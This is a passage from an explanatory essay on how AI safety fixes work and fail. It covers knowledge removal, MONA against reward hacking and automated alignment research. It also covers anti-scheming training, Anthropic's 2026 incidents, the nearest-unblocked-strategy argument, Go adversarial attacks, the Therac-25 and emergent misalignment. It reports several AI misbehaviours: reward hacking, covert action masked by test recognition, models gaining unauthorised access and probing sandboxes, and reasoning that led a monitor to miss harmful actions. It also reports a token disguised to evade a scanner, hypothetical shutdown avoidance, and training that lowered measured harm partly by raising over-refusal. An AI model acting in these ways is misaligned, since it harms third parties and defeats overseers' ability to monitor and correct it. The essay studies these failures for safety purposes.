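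*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the method to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. The researchers added one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When a model trained on text about viruses, it could use its general knowledge, but only the virology module changed. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. A vetted laboratory could receive a version with the virology module on.

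According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested, and the gap between having the module on and off widened with model size. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

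*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to existing models with a common design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add new experts to a trained model, move the hazardous knowledge into them, and remove them before release. This avoids retraining from scratch, but the method also uses a light round of unlearning to clean up the original weights, which could hide any remaining hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

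According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the largest experiments with gradient routing so far used models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion in training on examples. These experiments aimed to remove unintended behaviours, so they provide little evidence on whether removing knowledge would work in models that large.

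### Which knowledge a developer can remove

A developer has to find dangerous knowledge before removing it. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It would therefore remove about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones. A classifier that does well on its own test may also do poorly on real text. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial documents and added the most accurate one to their filter as a second check. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

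Some harms don't depend on any particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. An email assistant's readiness to obey a stranger's message is probably such a tendency, because there is no set of documents about obeying strangers that a developer could delete to remove it.

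The knowledge also has to be separable from what the model needs for useful work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) on this difficulty and gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It is unclear how a filter could remove knowledge of attacking and keep knowledge of defending. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Rathi and Radford's models can't competently give medical advice, whether dangerous or good.

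Finally, removing knowledge achieves little if the model can get it back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a model might also explain and combine sources that a novice couldn't follow. Their test doesn't measure this kind of help, because they designed its questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the right summary.

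A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses. A reader of the work of Roland and colleagues raises the same worry about models that keep learning after release, in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason its way to the missing knowledge gives a monitor more to notice. But the developer would then be relying on a safeguard again, in this case the monitor. Developers can remove a model's web access to stop it from looking something up, but they have no comparable way to stop it from working something out.

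## Changing what the system is trained to do

Removing knowledge from a model does little to prevent a harm that comes from its training objective. For example, an email assistant trained only to please its user may flatter them regardless of what it knows. Developers can foresee some of these harms by examining what the training rewards, and can sometimes remove them by rewarding something else.

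### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial software to score patients by risk, and offer extra help to those with the highest scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

The developer had trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Care for sicker patients tends to cost more. But Black patients have worse access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients.

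Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One sees several specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. Software that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first patient higher, although both need the same help. Training the software on more data would only make it better at predicting cost, when it should be predicting need.

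Obermeyer and colleagues kept the data and the training procedure but changed the target from cost alone to an index that combined cost with health. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that bias fell by 84%. The researchers measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same scores. In a national sample, this number fell from 48,772 to 7,758.

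They also calculated that removing the disparity entirely would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The new target removed most of the disparity but not all of it, so the 46.5% figure does not describe its result. This is still about as clear a case of redesign as there is, because anyone who knew that spending depends on access to care could have foreseen the harm, and the remedy required no new safeguard. However, different measures of fairness can conflict.

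### Finding an incentive in a diagram

The health software only made predictions. A system that acts can also change what its reward depends on, and designers can sometimes discover this before they train it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams mark the system's decision and its reward, and their arrows run from causes to effects.

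In one of their examples, a system chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks by two paths:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

$$\text{posts} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user. But because of the second path, it might also score higher by changing the user.

As an invented example, suppose the user clicks on 40% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones. Seeing an angry post makes the user angrier, and the next day they click on 60% of angry posts. If the system shows one post a day for two days, two calm posts earn an average of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks, while two angry posts earn 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. A system that maximises clicks will therefore make the user angry.

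Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one over a variable $X$ if, whichever optimal policy it follows, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if $d$ affected $X$ and everything else stayed the same. In the example, $U_{X_d}$ is the number of times a user would click on the usual posts if other posts had shaped their opinions.

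The researchers prove that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive by checking that no such path exists, without knowing any of the probabilities. Even if there is a path, the incentive may be absent or too weak to matter.

The designers could remove the path by changing the reward. A separate model would use the user's original opinions to predict whether they would click on each post, and the reward would count these predicted clicks instead of real ones. Calm posts would still earn 0.8, but angry posts would earn only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because the prediction ignores any change in the user's opinions. The user's new opinions would still affect their real clicks, but those clicks would no longer count toward the reward.

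This works only if the prediction is about the original user. If developers train the prediction model on clicks from people whom earlier posts have already made angry, the data will include the effect they wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one shown.

The redesign removes the incentive to change users' opinions, but their opinions may still change. A post that the original user would have liked might still make them angry, and the definition excludes such side effects by design.

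The diagrams can also show when a system will use information indirectly. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects their grades. The most accurate predictor will treat applicants differently by race, even though race is not one of its inputs. If gender has no effect on grades, using it would not make the predictions more accurate. The university can remove the incentive to treat applicants differently by race by withholding the name of the school, though this would probably make the predictions less accurate. But another input that correlates with race could bring the incentive back.

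This analysis depends on the diagram having the right arrows. These are easier to draw for the reward, because the designers choose it, than for the effect of posts on people's opinions. The results also describe optimal policies, whereas real training produces approximate ones, which may behave in ways that no incentive in the diagram explains.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it increases its count of wins without playing. Developers usually respond by changing the reward to discourage the bad behaviour, which works only if somebody notices it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that prevents some reward hacking even if nobody can detect it.

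The method targets hacks that take more than one step. In one experiment, a language model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests for a program, and another model rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct. It then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model could cheat by writing correct tests so simple that a bad program would pass them.

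Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the total of the current and future rewards,

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step to increase only

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows.

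Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 for being correct, and the program passes all of the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training (with $\gamma = 1$), simple tests earn a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and thorough tests earn 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the model learns to write simple ones. Under MONA, the first step, writing the tests, earns 1 either way. This removes the reason to switch to simple tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are simple, but it gives the model no particular reason to write thorough ones.

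Farquhar and colleagues compared ten ordinary training runs with ten runs using MONA. Ordinary training produced models with higher measured rewards, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

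Both kinds of training produced models that almost never triggered the monitor, but the ordinarily trained model still used nationality. For example, it described an English teacher's finances more sceptically than a Welsh teacher's identical finances, and then rejected the English teacher. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. A developer who looked only at the monitor's results would have thought both models were fine.

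Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that ordinary training creates control incentives over all later states and rewards, while MONA creates them only over the current step. A model trained with MONA may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

The overseer's approval also has to be independent of the outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision and based the approval on the result. The model being trained then learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of the summary it wrote in the first step, and the reward hacking returned.

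MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers also concede that MONA discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they expected people to catch.

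The language-model experiments had only two steps, and for the programming experiment the researchers first had to instruct the model to program badly so that training could improve it. A model might also hack its rewards because of a tendency it acquired elsewhere in training. But engineers can inspect the change MONA makes, as they can the removal of a send function, by reading the training code and seeing that later rewards do not count.

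### Searching for training methods automatically

The causes of many unwanted behaviours are less clearly understood, so developers try different training methods and measure which ones help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this work. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

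Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. It could then look at the other agents' results and try again. The agents were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code for violations. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

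The score for each benchmark (a standard test) was the *closed fraction*, the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training covered:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

For example, a model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to increase the geometric mean of their closed fractions. If a method closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average would be about 50%, but the geometric mean would be only

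$$(0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.01)^{1/3} \approx 18\%$$

The agents therefore could not do well by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Each of the ten problems also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method improved on the original model on all of them. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, models trained with the new methods did better than the original models on almost every problem. This is much better evidence than scores on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve.

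Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For example, 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A follow-up experiment suggests that the training objective mattered more than the examples. Agents that could change only the examples closed at most 6.0% of the sycophancy gap. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no such restrictions they closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

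The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers reported no methods from these 39 attempts.

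### What the benchmarks could miss

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of its gap, but on two others, one gap grew by 11.9% and the other shrank by only 2.0%. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results. Training can therefore appear to remove a foreseen harm when the model has only learned to handle one way of testing for it.

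*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports a similar contrast with an earlier automated system. After training against sycophancy, a model failed 5.3% of the time on unfamiliar queries that the system had written. On an independent benchmark, it still scored 42.0% for sycophancy, down from 68.0%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but a developer who saw only the first result would have been too optimistic.

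Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that damaged the models' general abilities, but their check was weak. It rejected a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following was so low that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts. If a model satisfies 75% of them, its margin of error is about

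$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The score could therefore fall by about 12 points before the two intervals stopped overlapping. The researchers estimate that the check could miss drops of about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten makes a real decline likely. This could matter for an email assistant, because a model that resists a stranger's instructions but also fails to follow its user's may cause other harms.

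A model can also appear safer by refusing more. In another experiment, agents worked for a week on all ten safety categories of a Petri audit at once, using a model with 32 billion weights. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. This check was failed by 69 of the 73 rejected methods. Fixing one category rarely made another much worse, so the main conflict was between overall safety and usefulness.

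The researchers also tried a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. It used only about 2,400 examples, so large improvements on a test can require little data.

None of these experiments tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method also needs a benchmark. If a failure is too new or too rare to have one, the agents have no score to improve, even if somebody can describe the failure in advance.

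### Training against covert actions

Tests become harder to interpret when a model can recognise them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting.

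Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they altered it to weaken the awareness.

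Suppose, as an extreme case with invented numbers, that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test but acts covertly 20% of the time otherwise. If training raised its recognition rate from 35% to 98%, the measured rate of covert action would fall from 0.65 × 20% = 13% to 0.02 × 20% = 0.4%, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed. The true effect of recognition was probably much smaller, but the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the reduction. The training also did not eliminate covert actions even in the tests, where a rate of 0.4% remained.

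### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic faced the opposite problem when Claude models treated a real environment as a test. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, identified two main tendencies. The models often explained away evidence that gave them a reason to stop, and they pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both, but had not anticipated the incidents from its pre-release tests. It had never tested the models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

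After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations with these features. One measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise. Another measured how often it tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary technical work.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
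| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate of severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, which was involved in the most serious incident, to roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but most earlier models had lower rates than the two newer ones. The sandbox results are stronger evidence of progress, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better in the sandbox than every older model.

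Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates too literally. Its testing tool is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in normal use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the results may not show what the model would do in a situation it believed was real.

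Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause of Mythos 5's unusual misalignment, but it identified a training decision that probably made the misalignment worse. It had developed exercises that the model could not complete without breaking a rule, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier, and its employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the misalignment.

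A later experiment supports this explanation. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

The same tendency can defeat a safeguard. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

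Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would have removed the route to outside systems without changing what the models were inclined to do. Training has greatly reduced many measured failures, but developers have rarely shown that it eliminated one. The closest result here is the 0% for Mythos 5.1 in the sandbox test, but even 100 runs without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and Anthropic says the model "almost never" probes the boundary.

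## Why a harm can return after a fix

A harm can return even after a fix that worked as its designers intended. The fix may have corrected only one of the hazard's causes. A system that pursues a goal may find another way to reach it, an attacker may find another weakness, and sometimes the fix itself is dangerous.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

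The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The hazard was that the machine could fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, giving the patient a highly concentrated dose.

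The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in unsafe conditions. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, but apparently ignored programming errors. AECL then dealt with the overdoses one at a time:

| Overdose | AECL's response |
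|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton | Redesigned the switches that reported the turntable's position |
| December 1985, Yakima | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler | Suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| April 1986, Tyler | Found a software fault and began to correct it |
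| January 1987, Yakima | Proposed a simple fix for a second software fault |

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected a switch. They improved it and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator asked for one, but AECL did not install it. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused this overdose too. The safety claim may also have done harm. A few months later, hospital staff in Yakima ruled out an overdose as the cause of a patient's strange burns, partly because AECL had told them how much safer the machine was.

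The fault behind the two fatal Tyler overdoses depended on how fast the operator typed. She entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she made the correction in that time, one part of the program acted on it and another did not. So the turntable moved into position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

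The fault behind the second Yakima accident was in a different part of the program, so correcting the Tyler fault could not have prevented it. While the machine was being set up, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check.

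The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe. In an internal memo that Leveson and Turner quote, the agency accepted that AECL's plan would probably correct the Tyler faults but did not express the same confidence in the system as a whole. The FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected too much radiation.

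The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner explain that its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

The interlock is a safeguard, since the machine still needs the strong beam for X-rays. But it works regardless of which software fault put the turntable in the wrong place, so its designers did not have to find every fault. It loses this advantage if it depends on the software it is meant to check. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

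### Another route to the same goal

A system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal can adapt to corrections, unlike the faults in AECL's Therac-25. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some supply ships away from the battle. Eurisko used warships as supply ships and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. In an account quoted in the comments on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Lenat says the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One involved a damaged ship sinking itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

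Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls this kind of result the "nearest unblocked strategy". The argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on a website about alignment theory, runs roughly as follows:

1. A system chooses the option that scores highest on its objective.
2. The option proves harmful, so developers forbid or penalise it.
3. The objective is otherwise unchanged, so options that scored well for the same reason still do.
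4. The system chooses the best option that the ban does not cover, which is often very similar to the forbidden one.
5. As the system becomes more capable, it finds new options, and some of them score higher than the one its developers were happy with.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that handles complaints and is rewarded for each one it closes. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

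| What the assistant does | Complaints closed, out of 100 | Customers who later confirm that the problem is solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the complaint without replying | 100 | 5 |
| Closes it unless the customer replies within an hour | 95 | 10 |
| Asks for a document that few customers have kept, and closes the complaint when it does not arrive | 80 | 10 |
| Solves the problem | 60 | 55 |

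The assistant starts with the first option and moves to the second, then the third, as the company bans each one. After the third ban, it solves customers' problems, and the company may think the fix is complete. Then an update lets the assistant phone customers. All three bans still work, but the harm returns because the assistant learns that it can talk 85 out of 100 customers into withdrawing their complaints.

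The company could instead reward confirmed solutions. Solving the problem would then score 55 and the other original options at most 10, so the assistant would have no reason to choose those options and the company wouldn't need to ban them. The company could also limit what the assistant can do by letting only customers close complaints. Both changes affect many options at once, including some that nobody has thought of, but they can still fail. If the assistant could pressure 70 out of 100 customers into confirming a solution they never got, the new objective would reward that too.

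The argument therefore applies to fixes that leave both the objective and the search for high scores in place. Arbital also limits it to domains with too many options to list and to goals that nobody can specify exactly. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays almost the same role. In chess, programmers can define a win exactly, so they do not need endless patches to specify good play.

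A problem is "patch-resistant" if it reappears in another form after most simple fixes. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives the example of a machine that can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Its programmers penalise it for deleting its shutdown function, so it arranges to restart after each shutdown. They penalise it for running after a shutdown, so it builds another agent to carry on its work. The same page describes a patch-resistant problem that researchers solved. Early AI programs could not reason properly about a burglar alarm that an earthquake might also set off, and programmers kept adding rules for special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what, made those rules unnecessary.

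People disagree about whether developers will build systems with this vulnerability. In a comment on Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal minus a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", but expects sensible developers to avoid such designs for that reason. Another hope is that a system could learn the general rule behind its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and might infer that it should not break any vases.

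Language models learn general rules from examples, which makes them less literal than the machines in these stories, but they do not always learn the right rule. In Anthropic's automated-researcher study, gains on one prompt-injection benchmark hardly carried over to two others. The OpenAI model that disguised an authentication token after a scanner had blocked it found a nearby workaround, much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. One case does not show how common the behaviour is, but this one happened in a real system during ordinary work.

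### Go programs and the opponents they had not met

After each fix, outside attackers can search again for a way to cause the harm, even if the system itself is not searching for anything. Researchers have tested this in Go, where programs play far better than people.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it, but it won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo. It usually won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them. KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and the old opponent stopped winning. The researchers then trained the opponent further against the improved program, and the opponent won 47% of 400 games.

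*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied whether any of three redesigns could do better. The conditions were favourable, because the program was already superhuman, its opponents could make only legal moves, and people can easily learn to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer had chosen the first redesign, which started a small share of training games from hand-written positions containing the weakness. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that opponent. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate groups of stones by local patterns, which might fail for large rings.

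Each redesigned program lost to newly trained opponents:

| Redesign | New opponent's win rate | Search steps the program used per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first opponent | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second opponent | 42% | 65,536 |
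| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo plays better when it searches more, and 512 steps of search are enough to make it superhuman. The opponent with the 91% win rate was trained with only 6% as much computation as the program it beat. It also found a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other opponents in the table all used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next.

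The redesigns did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. Training the opponent that won 42% took about a quarter as much computation as training the program itself. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed opponent took little computation. In their nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. They think a program might become fully robust if researchers could find attacks faster and train it on many more of them.

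The new network is the most instructive of the three because it tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. If they had, replacing them should have removed it. But at 512 search steps, the new program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may rarely have to defend a ring. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

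A similar pattern has since appeared outside Go, in quantum computing. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder uses measurements to work out which errors have occurred. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an AI attacker that fooled one such decoder 91.2% of the time. After the researchers retrained the decoder, the same attacker succeeded 16.2% of the time. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The retraining had also lowered the decoder's ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%.

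Studies of language models in 2025 and 2026 found that many defences that stopped known attacks failed when attackers adapted to them. CaMeL avoids this problem for the hazard it eliminates because it does not depend on recognising attacks.

### Fixes that create a hazard

Chemists use the term *regrettable substitution* for a replacement that has an unexpected hazard of its own. For example, manufacturers phased out dichloromethane as a brake cleaner because of its environmental effects, but its replacement, n-hexane, proved to be toxic to nerves. This mistake is easy to make because scientists have usually studied the old substance well, while the new one may have little or no safety data. The new one can then look safer simply because nobody has tested it.

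A substitution can also move a hazard to other people. For example, N-vinylformamide can replace acrylamide, a potent nerve poison, and is safer to use. But manufacturers need highly toxic hydrogen cyanide to make it, so the substitution reduces the risk to users but may increase the risk to the workers who produce it.

Retraining a language model carries a similar risk, because the training that changes one behaviour can affect others. The declines in instruction-following in the automated-researcher study may be an example. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger one, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave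 humans, while the original model gave none.

This experiment shows that a developer can't assume narrow training will have narrow effects, though the training on insecure code was not meant to make the model safer. When the researchers trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. What the model learned apparently depended on whether the flawed code looked like a betrayal of the user.

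In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and even sabotaged safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Ordinary safety training with chat-like examples made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in tasks where it acted on its own, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was gone. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that developers who notice emergent misalignment could largely reverse it with a few hundred good examples.

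### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

All these cases leave open the possibility that a better fix would have worked. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, consider a more pessimistic argument, on which even successful safety measures can make matters worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up, it would be unkind to give it to her, because she would only fall from higher. Their argument has four premises:

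1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. With safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, nobody should take such measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

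A small model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that a failure in year $t$ does $t^2$ units of harm. Without a safety measure AI fails in year 2 and does 4 units. With it, AI fails in year 5, if at all, and does 25. If $p$ is the chance that it still fails, the measure reduces expected harm when

$$25p < 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 16\%$$

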